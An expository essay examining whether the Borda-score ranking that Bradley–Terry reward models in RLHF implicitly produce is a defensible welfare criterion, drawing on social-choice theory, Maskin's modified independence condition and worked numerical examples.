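# Whether Borda-style aggregation is a defensible welfare criterion for AI alignment

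## Borda scores, Condorcet winners and welfare criteria

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people like its answers better. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers use many thousands of these choices to train the model. People often disagree, so the training has to turn conflicting choices into a single ranking of answers. Under idealised conditions, this ranking matches that of the Borda count, a voting method named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. It is a separate question whether an answer's rank also shows how good it is for the people who made the choices, and voting theorists and economists debated parts of that question long before anyone trained a language model.

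### How comparisons train a reward model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then have annotators compare pairs of answers, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

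Lambert illustrates this kind of difference with two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress before suggesting a quick run-through and some rest. Neither reply is correct in the way that the answer to a sum is. Where a program can check the answer, developers now use another technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. Annotators can easily differ on both.

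Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than grades. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that comparisons are often more reliable too. To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that each answer has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

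chance of preferring *a* to *b* = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of *a* − score of *b*))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one unit higher than another wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two units higher wins about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices most probable.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. The scores have no natural zero, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device", and recommends judging it by how well it predicts comparisons it was not trained on and by the behaviour that results from it.

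### Why disagreement calls for a rule

Suppose annotators choose answer *y* over answer *x* in 55 of every 100 comparisons. They might all share a standard by which *y* is slightly better, with some of them making mistakes, or 55 people might firmly prefer *y* and 45 just as firmly prefer *x*. The two cases produce the same data once the choices are pooled and anonymized. Training gives each answer a score in both cases, but only in the first is there a common standard for the reward model to estimate.

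Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators disagree, reward modelling does more than estimate preferences. It also combines the annotators' judgements into one collective preference, without showing how. This is usually called implicit aggregation, because the training procedure combines conflicting preferences by a rule that nobody chose. More data would not resolve the conflict, because a single score can only place *y* above *x*, place *x* above *y* or leave them level, and each of these overrules at least one annotator.

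The choice of order also matters in practice. In the last step of RLHF, developers decide how much weight to give a high score relative to staying close to the original model. Halpern and colleagues point out that when the score gets a lot of weight, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability from one answer to the other.

With only two answers, most people would let the majority decide, and almost every common voting method does so. The methods can produce different winners once there are three or more answers.

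### The Borda score and the Condorcet winner

In the best-known form of the Borda count, each person ranks all the answers and gives each answer one point for every answer ranked below it. With three answers, first place is worth 2 points, second 1 and last 0. The answer with the most points wins.

Borda scores can also be computed from pairwise shares. The pairwise share of one answer over another is the proportion of people who prefer the first to the second, and an answer's Borda score is the average of its pairwise shares against all its rivals. When everyone has a full ranking, this average puts the answers in the same order as the points do. An answer gets one point from a person for each rival that person ranks lower, so its point total equals the number of people who prefer it to each rival, summed over all rivals. Dividing that total by the number of people times the number of rivals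 gives the average share, and this doesn't change the order because the divisor is the same for every answer.

In *On elections by ballot*, Borda proved this for three candidates. He noted that a candidate gets two votes in the pairwise contests for each first place, one for each second place and none for each last place. In his example, 21 electors give candidates A, B and C 37, 42 and 47 points, and 16, 21 and 26 votes in the pairwise contests. Each candidate's point total is 21 higher than their vote total only because Borda also gave a point for last place, which adds one point per elector.

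The version with pairwise shares is more useful for reward models, because annotators typically compare two answers at a time and need not rank a whole list. Halpern and colleagues accordingly define an answer's Borda score as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores if it is trained on unlimited comparisons and can assign any score to any answer.

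In an example adapted from Maskin (2024), *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, 55 of 100 people rank three answers *y*, *x*, *z*, from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them *x*, *z*, *y*.

| Answer | Points from the 55 (*y*, *x*, *z*) | Points from the 45 (*x*, *z*, *y*) | Total | Average pairwise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 55 | 90 | 145 | (0.45 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.725 |
| *y* | 110 | 0 | 110 | (0.55 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.55 |
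| *z* | 0 | 45 | 45 | (0.00 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.225 |

The Borda count picks *x* by a wide margin. But 55% of the people rank *y* first, and it would beat either *x* or *z* by 55 to 45 in a straight vote. That makes *y* the Condorcet winner, the answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda.

The lead of *x* comes entirely from *z*. Everyone prefers *x* to *z*, whereas 45 people prefer *z* to *y*. An advocate of majority comparisons would consider this irrelevant, because nobody ranks *z* first and 55 of the 100 people still prefer *y* to *x*. Maskin, who uses the example to build up to a theorem that singles out the Borda count among rules of its kind, thinks that the position of *z* carries information. The 45 rank *z* between *x* and *y*, which suggests that they prefer *x* to *y* by a wide margin.

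A Condorcet winner need not be many voters' first choice. In Borda's own example, only 6 of the 21 electors put C first, but C beats both A and B by 13 votes to 8. The Borda count agrees with the majority comparisons in this example. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If three people rank the answers *x*, *y*, *z*, then *y*, *z*, *x*, and then *z*, *x*, *y*, each answer loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Borda scores always yield an order, though here all three answers tie.

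### The dispute of the 1780s

Borda read his memoir to the Paris Academy of Sciences on 21 July 1784, a week after Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, had announced a book on the mathematics of voting. Borda defended evenly spaced points by arguing that a ranking gives no reason to put the middle candidate closer to the top than to the bottom. Condorcet's book came out in 1785 and treated an unnamed "celebrated Geometer" coolly. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, reports the book's counterexample, in which candidate A narrowly beats B and easily beats C among 81 voters, but B wins the Borda count whatever points are given for first and second place, provided a first place is worth more. No reply from Borda is known. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, worked from the Academy's records and found no evidence that the two men debated the matter,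 so later readers largely created the famous quarrel. The Academy adopted Borda's method for its membership elections in 1795.

Borda was looking for the electors' collective wish. Condorcet, as Barnett explains, treated votes as fallible judgements about which law or candidate would best serve the common good, and wanted the decision most likely to be correct. Neither man was adding up how well each elector would fare.

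### What a welfare criterion has to do

A welfare criterion is a rule that says which of two outcomes is better for the people concerned. It differs from a rule that predicts what people will choose and from one that settles conflicts between their choices. Maskin distinguishes a voting rule, which only names a winner, from what economists call a social welfare function, which ranks all the alternatives. A reward model scores every answer, so it resembles a social welfare function. But the name is little evidence that such a function measures welfare. Plurality voting can also rank every candidate, by counting first places, and few people would think that ranking measures anyone's good.

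Writers most often compare the Borda score with utilitarian welfare, which is the average of people's utilities, or how strongly each person prefers things. Suppose, in the example, that everyone's best answer has utility 1 and their worst 0. Then *y* has an average of 0.55, all of it from the majority. The average for *x* is 0.45, from the people who like it best, plus 0.55 times its utility for the majority. If the majority find *x* nearly as good as *y*, at 0.9, then *x* averages 0.945 and is much the better answer. If they find it nearly as bad as *z*, at 0.1, then *x* averages 0.505 and *y* is better. The two answers have equal averages when the majority's utility for *x* is about 0.18.

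The rankings and Borda scores are the same throughout. If everyone's middle answer lies exactly halfway between their best and their worst, the utilitarian average for *x* is 0.725, the same as its Borda score, and the averages for *y* and *z* also match their Borda scores. Borda defended even spacing as a way to count votes, but here it is an assumption about how much people care. The calculation also assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for every person, and rankings cannot confirm either assumption.

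### Three claims about Borda

People who call the Borda count defensible may have quite different claims in mind.

The strongest claim for the Borda score is that it measures welfare, so that an answer with a higher score is usually better for the people concerned. In the example, this would mean that the gain to the 45 people who get *x* outweighs the loss to the 55 who would rather have had *y*. Whether that is true depends on how much each person stands to gain or lose, and on whether the answer an annotator prefers is actually better for the annotator.

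Someone could give up that claim and still hold that Borda settles disagreement fairly. The rule gives every person's ranking the same weight and favours no answer in advance, and the people who lose might accept the result for those reasons. A procedure can be fair in this way without producing the best available outcome. Two people who toss a coin for the last seat on a bus may both regard the toss as fair without supposing that the seat will go to whoever needs it more. Conversely, someone might grant that *x* produces more welfare in total and still insist that the 55 are entitled to *y* because they are the majority.

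The most modest claim is that Borda is a tolerable default when nobody has chosen an aggregation rule, since training a reward model on pooled comparisons always applies some rule. Defending this claim requires showing that Borda's mistakes are tolerable and that the realistic alternatives are either no better or too hard to implement. This depends partly on engineering and institutions, where voting theory is less helpful.

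An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. The idea that rankings reveal the strength of people's preferences supports the claim about welfare. It is doubtful that it also supports the claim about fairness, since many people think a vote should count the same however strongly the voter feels. Maskin allows for this view, writing that even if intensities have no place in political elections, they are central to much of welfare economics. Similarly, Borda scores always produce an order, even when majority preferences form a cycle, which makes the rule convenient as a default but does not show that the top-ranked answer is good for anyone.

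An objection to Borda as a measure of welfare is likewise not always a reason to abandon the rule. If a survey found that the 55 people in the example dislike *x* almost as much as *z*, that would be strong evidence against Borda as a measure of their welfare. But a developer who had only the pairwise choices, and could not ask how strongly anyone felt, might still have reason to keep the rule.

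## How reward models come to rank answers by Borda score

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the link between Bradley–Terry reward models and Borda scores as a theorem about hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. It includes the annotator's identity when developers pool the choices anonymously. In one of the paper's examples, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Income largely determines whether a customer wants to read about grants for low-income students, but the reward model does not receive it as input.

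Hidden context also includes the instruction an annotator followed, the day of the week and random lapses of judgement. The theorem therefore applies to a single annotator whose judgements are inconsistent, as well as to two annotators who disagree.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a prompt has unlimited comparisons, annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score. The trained model then ranks the answers by Borda score.

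The proof starts from the loss, the measure of error that training tries to make as small as possible. For a pair of answers *a* and *b*, the observed share is the proportion of choices that favour *a*, and the predicted share is the proportion that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the current scores. The loss on the pair is

−(observed share) × log(predicted share) − (1 − observed share) × log(1 − predicted share)

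The loss on a pair is smallest when the predicted share of comparisons won by *a* equals the observed share. If the score of *a* rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate equal to the predicted share minus the observed share. For example, if the predicted share is 50% and the observed share is 70%, the rate is −0.2, so raising the score of *a* slightly reduces the loss.

But *a* has only one score, which is used in its comparisons with every rival. The total loss stops falling when no small change to any score would reduce it. For *a*, this means the gaps between predicted and observed shares add up to zero across all its rivals. Its average predicted share then equals its average observed share, which is its Borda score. The prediction against one rival can still be badly wrong, as long as opposite errors against other rivals offset it.

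If *a* scores higher than *b*, the formula predicts a larger share for *a* than for *b* against any third answer, and more than half for *a* in the contest between the two. So *a* has the higher average predicted share, and therefore the higher Borda score. Answers with equal scores have equal averages for the same reason, so the reward model's scores and the Borda scores rank the answers in the same order.

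Sometimes the loss has no minimum. For example, if there are only two answers and everyone prefers the same one, widening the gap between their scores always reduces the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which guarantees exactly one minimum. The averages no longer match exactly, but the answers keep the same order because the term the penalty adds to the equation also rises with the score.

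### What the fitted model predicts in the example

The proof holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. If the model were true, the answer with the highest score would win more than half of the choices against each rival, so it would be both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. The two winners can differ only when no set of scores reproduces the observed shares.

The running example is such a case. Training places *x* about 0.53 above *y*, and *y* about 0.99 above *z*.

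| Comparison | Observed share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| *x* over *y* | 45% | 63% |
| *x* over *z* | 100% | 82% |
| *y* over *z* | 55% | 73% |

Each of the model's predictions is wrong by about 18 percentage points, but the average for each answer equals its Borda score. The model predicts that *x* will win 63% of choices against *y* and 82% against *z*, which average 72.5%, a Borda score of 0.725. For *y* the predictions are 37% and 73%, which average 55%, and for *z* they are 18% and 27%, which average 22.5%.

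More data would not correct the prediction that most people prefer *x* to *y*. To predict otherwise, the model would have to score *y* above *x*. It would then also predict that more people prefer *y* to *z* than prefer *x* to *z*, when in fact all 100 people prefer *x* to *z* and only 55 prefer *y* to *z*. Training leads the model to score *x* above *y* because that gives the smaller total loss.

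A developer would therefore be wrong to read the reward gap between *x* and *y* as a forecast of how people would vote. The gap isn't an estimate of average utility either. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people could report their utilities as numbers, fitting a score to those reports by least squares would give each answer its average utility, even with hidden context. Comparisons lead to Borda scores instead, so using them to measure welfare requires a further argument connecting Borda scores to welfare.

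### From chess tournaments to language models

Ernst Zermelo derived the equality between average predicted and average observed shares in the late 1920s, in a paper on chess later translated as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001). When every pair of players meets equally often, organisers can rank players by the number of games they won. Zermelo wanted to rank players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He gave each player an unknown strength and assumed that a player's chance of winning was their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. The logarithms of those strengths are the scores in the model now called Bradley–Terry.

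According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley and Terry rediscovered the equality in 1952, and Ford rediscovered it in 1957. Later writers restated it, still assuming that the true win probabilities followed the model. In *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009), Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the result in the form closest to the modern theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues then brought it to RLHF.

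In 1983 Stephen Goddard objected to ranking players in a round-robin tournament by their number of wins, and proposed another method. *Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments* replied that his criterion of fairness was open to the same objections he had raised, and that a general class of models of competition leads to ranking players by wins.

This history gives Borda's defenders limited support. A chess result is evidence of the players' strength, and the model assumes that each player has a single strength to estimate. Annotators who firmly disagree may share no single standard for the scores to estimate. The equations can still be solved for their comparisons, so a solution doesn't show that the scores measure anything.

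### Missing and uneven comparisons

Annotators compare only a small sample of possible answers, so many pairs never come up. If nobody in the running example compared *x* with *z*, the model could fit the other two pairs perfectly by scoring *y* about 0.2 above both *x* and *z*. Then *y* would rank first and *x* would tie with *z*, although everyone prefers *x* to *z*. Collecting more comparisons of the other two pairs would not correct this ranking.

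Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for any distribution of answers, even if some pairs are more common than others, provided that both answers in each pair come from that same distribution. An answer's Borda score is then its average share of wins against rivals, weighted by how often each rival appears, so a developer has to know which answers annotators compared to interpret the ranking. If answers face different mixes of rivals, the last step of the proof fails, because a high average share may only reflect weak rivals. Zermelo designed his model to correct for this in chess, and when players face different mixes of opponents, its ranking can differ from one based on a simple average of wins.

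*Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, points out two ways real data collection can be uneven. Developers may show annotators too many long or controversial answers, and different groups of annotators may judge different pairs. In the second case, an answer's average share depends partly on who judged it.

### How a restricted reward model can overrule everyone

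If each annotator has a consistent ranking, a Bradley–Terry model that can give each answer any score never reverses a unanimous preference. When everyone prefers *a* to *b*, anyone who prefers *b* to some third answer also prefers *a* to it. So *a* does at least as well as *b* against every other answer and always beats *b*, which gives it the higher Borda score.

Actual reward models can't set each answer's score independently. They have to score answers that no annotator has seen, so they compute every score from features of the text, using the same parameters. Changing the parameters to raise one answer's score usually changes the scores of others.

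Suppose the reward model in the running example could use only an answer's length, and that *y* has 100 words, *z* has 200 and *x* has 205. Its scores must then either always rise with length or always fall with it. Everyone prefers *x* to *z*, but those answers differ by only five words, so scoring longer answers higher barely improves that prediction. Scoring shorter answers higher improves the predictions for both comparisons with *y*, which is at least 100 words shorter than either of the other answers.

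Each comparison pulls the model towards shorter or longer answers in proportion to the difference in length multiplied by how far the share is from 50%. The two comparisons with *y* pull towards shorter answers with a total of 100 × 0.05 + 105 × 0.05 = 10.25, and the unanimous comparison pulls towards longer ones with 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The best fit therefore favours short answers and ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*. This puts *x*, which ranked first when the scores were unconstrained, below *z*, even though everyone prefers *x* to *z*.

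The problem remains even with better features than length, which cannot by itself express the majority's ranking. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features, and assume that suitable weights can express each annotator's ranking. Any one annotator's weights would then give a reward that respects every unanimous preference. They prove that training can still produce a reward that violates a unanimous preference, both with the Bradley–Terry loss and with a broad family of similar losses.

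Ge and colleagues give an example with two features, in which answer *a* has the values (2, 1), *b* (1, 1) and *c* (0, 0). A larger group ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, and a smaller group ranks them in reverse. With suitable group sizes, the best fit gives weight only to the first feature. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of *c* has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. The smaller group prefers the copy to *c* because it dislikes the first feature. The larger group also prefers the copy because it values the second feature enough to accept the loss. But the trained reward depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it scores the copy below *c* although both groups prefer the copy. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports a wrong parameter value in the published proof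 and notes that correcting it establishes the theorem.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on how far apart the model can push scores overall. The limit arises because, when groups disagree about a pair, a large gap between its scores makes the prediction badly wrong for one group and so incurs a high loss. Comparisons between very different answers, and kinds of comparison that appear often, have the most influence over which answers the model separates within that limit. A comparison between two near-identical answers has little influence, even if everyone agrees about which is better.

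Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with a single hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Their polynomial example needs more answers as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Conversely, a linear reward on two features satisfies unanimity when there are three answers that do not lie on a line, provided the comparisons are complete and the loss has a minimum, because the model can then set every gap between scores freely. The failure comes from having too many answers for the model's flexibility, and language models can produce an enormous number of answers.

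Changing which answers are compared may help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared answers are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions of the feature space. They present this as a reason to design datasets more carefully, though annotators' actual comparisons are unlikely to be so regular.

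Nasipuri and colleagues leave the data unchanged and allow each answer a small adjustment on top of its linear score. They look for the smallest total adjustment that makes the rewards agree with unanimous preferences, and with majority preferences when those do not conflict. The adjustments cannot carry over to new answers, so the researchers also developed a method for training the linear part to violate fewer of these preferences on its own. On a dataset that recorded each annotator's preferences, this method produced 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model. That figure combines unanimous and majority preferences, so it does not show how often the ordinary model went against unanimous ones.

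The theorems show that such reversals are possible, but not how often they occur in deployed systems. Halpern and colleagues consider perfect unanimity unlikely in practice, and note that developers often train the features along with the reward instead of keeping them fixed. Even so, a defender of Borda cannot assume that a reward model has the virtues of the Borda count, because the trained model can lack one of the least controversial of them, respect for unanimous preferences.

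### What happens when the language model learns from the scores

When developers train the language model on the scores, they usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result for a fixed prompt:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β sets the trade-off between increasing reward and staying close to the original model. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that rises with its reward. Under the conditions of the theorem, answers with higher Borda scores therefore get larger factors. The final probabilities need not follow the Borda order, because they also depend on the original probabilities.

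Suppose the original model gives *x* 10% of the time, *y* 60% and *z* 30%. The fitted rewards from the running example then lead to these results:

| Answer | Original model | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 10% | 19% | 70% |
| *y* | 60% | 68% | 30% |
| *z* | 30% | 13% | under 1% |

At β = 1, the probability of *x* nearly doubles, but the model still gives *y* most of the time. At β = 5, it mostly gives *x*. With no penalty, it would always give *x*.

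*The Sign Estimator* (2025) explains that the drift penalty makes the sizes of the gaps between scores matter, as well as their order. Without the penalty, any two reward functions that rank answers in the same order lead to the same best answer, but with it they can produce different language models. In the running example, how often users see *x* therefore depends on the gap of 0.53 between *x* and *y*. Like the Borda scores, this gap contains no information about how much the majority would mind getting *x*.

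### How far the theorem reaches today

*Aggregation* extends the Borda result to direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using the change in an answer's probability as an implicit reward. The paper describes the trained model as raising each answer's probability in proportion to its Borda score, but this does not hold in general. In the running example with β = 1, training raises the probability of *x* relative to *y* by a factor of 1.70, whereas the ratio of their Borda scores is 1.32. The factors by which training multiplies the answers' probabilities still follow the Borda order, even when the Bradley–Terry model is false.

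Written principles such as helpfulness and honesty can also guide the choice between answers, in place of people's own preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy call this constitutional-style alignment. If a developer pools these choices and trains a Bradley–Terry model on them, the same equations apply, with principles in place of voters. An answer's Borda score is then its average success under the principles. How that score relates to anyone's welfare depends on who wrote the principles and how well they chose them, so arguments about the strength of people's preferences no longer apply directly.

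Other parts of training fall outside the theorem. When a program checks whether an answer is correct, there are no comparisons to aggregate. When developers replace each set of conflicting choices with the majority's choice before training, the result is the Copeland rule, a different voting method. Some newer methods train a language model on how often one answer is chosen over another, without reducing those frequencies to one score per answer.

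Recent academic work still treats Bradley–Terry reward models as standard. Nasipuri and colleagues (October 2026) call learning from human preference data the dominant route to aligning language models with human values, and describe the Bradley–Terry fit as typical, but the reward-modelling work they cite for this dates from 2017 to 2022. The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues also describes the usual method in general terms and does not list what developers now use. These accounts support treating the Borda result as relevant to preference-based training, but they do not show how much of a current model's behaviour comes from it.

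## Whether rank shows how strongly people prefer

People who defend the Borda score as a measure of welfare rely on the idea that the position of *z* in the running example shows how strongly people prefer *x* to *y*. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether one answer is better than another for a group depends on how strongly each person prefers it, as well as on how many people do.
2. Nobody can observe the strength of a preference directly.
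3. The number of other answers that a person ranks between two answers is evidence of how strongly that person prefers one to the other.
4. A welfare criterion should therefore use that number.

Anyone who measures welfare by average utility already accepts that the strength of preferences matters. The harder questions are how well rankings show that strength, and whether this evidence supports the Borda score or some other way of awarding points by rank.

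Maskin argues that the strength of a preference, unlike its order, can't be observed. An experimenter who doubts that someone prefers *x* to *y* can offer both and see which one the person takes, but there is no similar test of how strongly they prefer it. Economists sometimes use lotteries to measure strength. If a person is indifferent between getting a middle option for certain and an 80% chance of the best option with a 20% chance of the worst, economists assign the middle option a utility of 0.8. But that number also reflects how the person feels about risk, which Maskin considers distinct from strength of preference. Asking people for numbers gives them a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two options and a straight vote would give them no reason to lie. Maskin concludes that rankings are the only remaining way to infer strength.

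### Maskin's change to Arrow's condition

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a condition that excludes this inference. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no social welfare function can satisfy IIA and also produce a ranking for every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one person a dictator.

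The Borda count violates IIA. Suppose the 45 people moved *z* to last place, so that they ranked the answers *x*, *y*, *z*. Nobody would have changed their mind about *x* and *y*, but *y*'s Borda score would rise from 0.55 to 0.775, above *x*'s, which would stay at 0.725.

Maskin accepts the usual reason for IIA, that a losing candidate should not be able to spoil an election for someone else. In his example, inspired by the 2016 Republican presidential primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio. Another 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and the remaining 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump. If each voter names only a favourite, Trump wins with 40% because Rubio draws votes away from Kasich, whom 60% of voters prefer to Trump. Nothing like this happens in the running example, where nobody ranks *z* first.

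Maskin therefore replaces IIA with a weaker condition, modified IIA. If people change their rankings but each person keeps *x* and *y* in the same order, with the same number of other options between them, modified IIA requires the social ranking of *x* and *y* to stay the same. This condition still prevents Rubio from spoiling the election. The 25% of voters who rank him first have nobody between Kasich and Trump, and that would remain true if they moved him to last place, so the move cannot change whether Kasich or Trump is higher in the social ranking. In the running example, however, *z* is no longer between *x* and *y* after it moves to last place, so modified IIA allows the social ranking of *x* and *y* to change.

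Maskin uses a probability argument to show why the options in between matter. Suppose that before seeing a person's ranking, an observer has no reason to expect one answer to suit that person better than another. Then the person's utilities are exchangeable, meaning that whatever the three values are, every way of assigning them to *x*, *y* and *z* is equally likely. If the values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the gap between *x* and *y* is 0.8 when *z* lies between them, 0.3 when *z* is last and 0.5 when *z* is first. The gap is widest with *z* in the middle whatever the values are, so the observer can expect a stronger preference in that case.

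With three answers, exchangeability also determines how much stronger the preference between two of them is expected to be when the third, *z*, ranks between them. The gap between first and last is the sum of the two gaps between neighbors, and when *z* is not in the middle, it is equally likely to be first or last. The expected gap between the other two answers is therefore exactly twice as large when *z* is in the middle, which is the ratio the Borda count uses. But this holds only if the observer ignores whether *z* is above or below the pair, even though the full rankings reveal this.

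Maskin gave an earlier version of the argument in *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule* (2022), where he assumed that each utility was an independent draw from the same distribution. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption. For example, it allows some people to like all three answers more than others do.

When the answers can be read, it is still a strong assumption that people prefer *x* to *y* more strongly if they rank more answers between them. If *z* is a slightly clumsier edit of *x*, people who prefer *x* to *y* will probably rank *z* between them, however weak that preference is. Maskin replies that a society often chooses its rule before it knows which options the rule will rank, so it has no grounds yet for treating them differently. Developers are in a similar position, since they choose a training method before they see most of the prompts and answers. The reply supports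 using the number of answers in between as a general policy, but it doesn't show that this number indicates strength of preference for a particular prompt whose answers anyone can inspect.

### From the modified condition to the Borda count

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only social welfare function that satisfies modified IIA together with six other conditions. The function must rank the options for every possible set of individual rankings, and it must treat all people alike and all options alike. If *x* rises relative to *y* in some people's rankings, *x* must not fall relative to *y* in the social ranking, and if the two were tied, *x* must now be ahead. Continuity requires, roughly, that tiny changes in the proportions of people holding each ranking never reverse a strict social ranking of two options. Ranking consistency requires that if several separate groups each produce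 the same social ranking, without ties, the top option stays on top when the groups merge.

A cycle like the earlier one shows the main idea of the proof. A third of people rank the options *x*, *y*, *z*, a third rank them *z*, *x*, *y* and a third rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. Each option is first, second and last equally often, so a function that treats all people alike and all options alike must produce a tie. Two of the three groups place *x* directly above *y*. Modified IIA makes those two groups interchangeable when comparing *x* with *y*, so *x* and *y* still tie if people move from one group to the other. So *x* and *y* tie whenever two-thirds of people place *x* one step above *y* and one-third place *y* two steps above *x*. Two one-step preferences cancel one two-step preference, as in the Borda count. Maskin extends the result by breaking other sets of rankings into parts that tie for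 similar reasons, then using continuity and ranking consistency to combine the parts.

This proof doesn't use utilities. It gives two one-step preferences the same weight as one two-step preference by treating people and options symmetrically, and Maskin remarks that none of his conditions directly mentions comparisons between people. The theorem therefore offers no new evidence about anyone's feelings to someone who doubts that these preferences deserve equal weight.

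Majority comparisons also satisfy modified IIA. According to Maskin, they satisfy all the other conditions except the requirement to produce a ranking in every case, which they fail when majority preferences form a cycle. So modified IIA permits a rule to use evidence about strength but doesn't require it. That requirement comes from combining modified IIA with the other conditions, including that the rule produce a ranking even when there is a cycle. In the running example, the majorities rank the answers *y*, *x*, *z* without a cycle. The theorem still requires *x* to come first because one rule has to cover all possible cases.

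Ranking consistency is also essential to the theorem. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructed rules for three candidates that differ from the Borda count but still satisfy modified IIA, treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, respect unanimity, and respond in the right direction to changes in support. Maskin quotes a rule by Gendler that satisfies every condition of the theorem except ranking consistency and departs from the Borda count only in fairly close contests.

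A utilitarian has good reason to accept ranking consistency, because if *x* has the highest average utility in each of several groups, it also has the highest average utility in the combined group. However, the condition is not itself a claim about how ranks relate to strength of preference.

Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, so the share holding any ranking can vary smoothly. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters by also requiring that the rule not be overly sensitive to small changes in preferences.

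### When equal steps are correct

A direct link to welfare needs an assumption about how utilities are distributed. Suppose a person's utilities for the answers are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so that every value in that range is equally likely. With *m* answers, the expected utility of the answer in position *k* from the bottom is

*k* / (*m* + 1)

For three answers, this gives 0.25 for last place, 0.5 for second and 0.75 for first. The steps are equal, just as they are in the Borda count. If the same distribution applies to everyone, and other people's rankings reveal nothing more about how strongly a given person feels, then

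expected average utility = (1 + (*m* − 1) × Borda score) / (*m* + 1)

In the running example, the expected averages are 0.6125 for *x*, 0.525 for *y* and 0.3625 for *z*. Someone who had only the rankings and accepted these assumptions would maximise expected welfare by choosing the answer with the highest Borda score.

Other distributions lead to other scoring rules by the same reasoning. Each rank's score is the expected utility of an answer at that rank, so the steps between ranks may be unequal. If first place scores 1 and last place scores 0, *x* beats *y* in the running example only if second place scores more than 2/11, the break-even value of about 0.18 found earlier.

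| Distribution of utilities | Value of second place | Average for *x* | Average for *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 0.725 | 0.55 |
| Exponential (low values common, high values rare) | 1/3 | 0.633 | 0.55 |
| Uniform draw raised to the ninth power | 1/6 | 0.542 | 0.55 |

In the last row, only about 7% of answers have more than half the maximum utility, so a person's favourite is usually much better than the runner-up, and *y* narrowly beats *x*. The exponential distribution is also skewed, but not enough to change the winner. With three answers, any symmetric distribution puts the expected value of second place halfway between first and last, so the normal distribution supports the Borda count as well as the uniform does. With four answers, the normal distribution makes second place worth about 0.64 and third about 0.36, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 under the Borda count.

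These calculations are fairly encouraging for Borda. The equal steps need not be exactly right, because *x* stays ahead over a wide range of values for second place. Problems arise when a few answers matter far more than the rest, as they might for a question about a medical emergency or a legal deadline.

Exponential utilities also reveal a limit of modified IIA. With three answers, the step from second place to first is worth twice as much as the step from last to second. A scoring rule that reflected this would give *x* a larger lead over *y* when *z* ranked below both than when *z* ranked above both. Modified IIA forbids that, because no answer lies between *x* and *y* in either case. A developer who knew that utilities were skewed would therefore have to ignore that knowledge to satisfy the condition.

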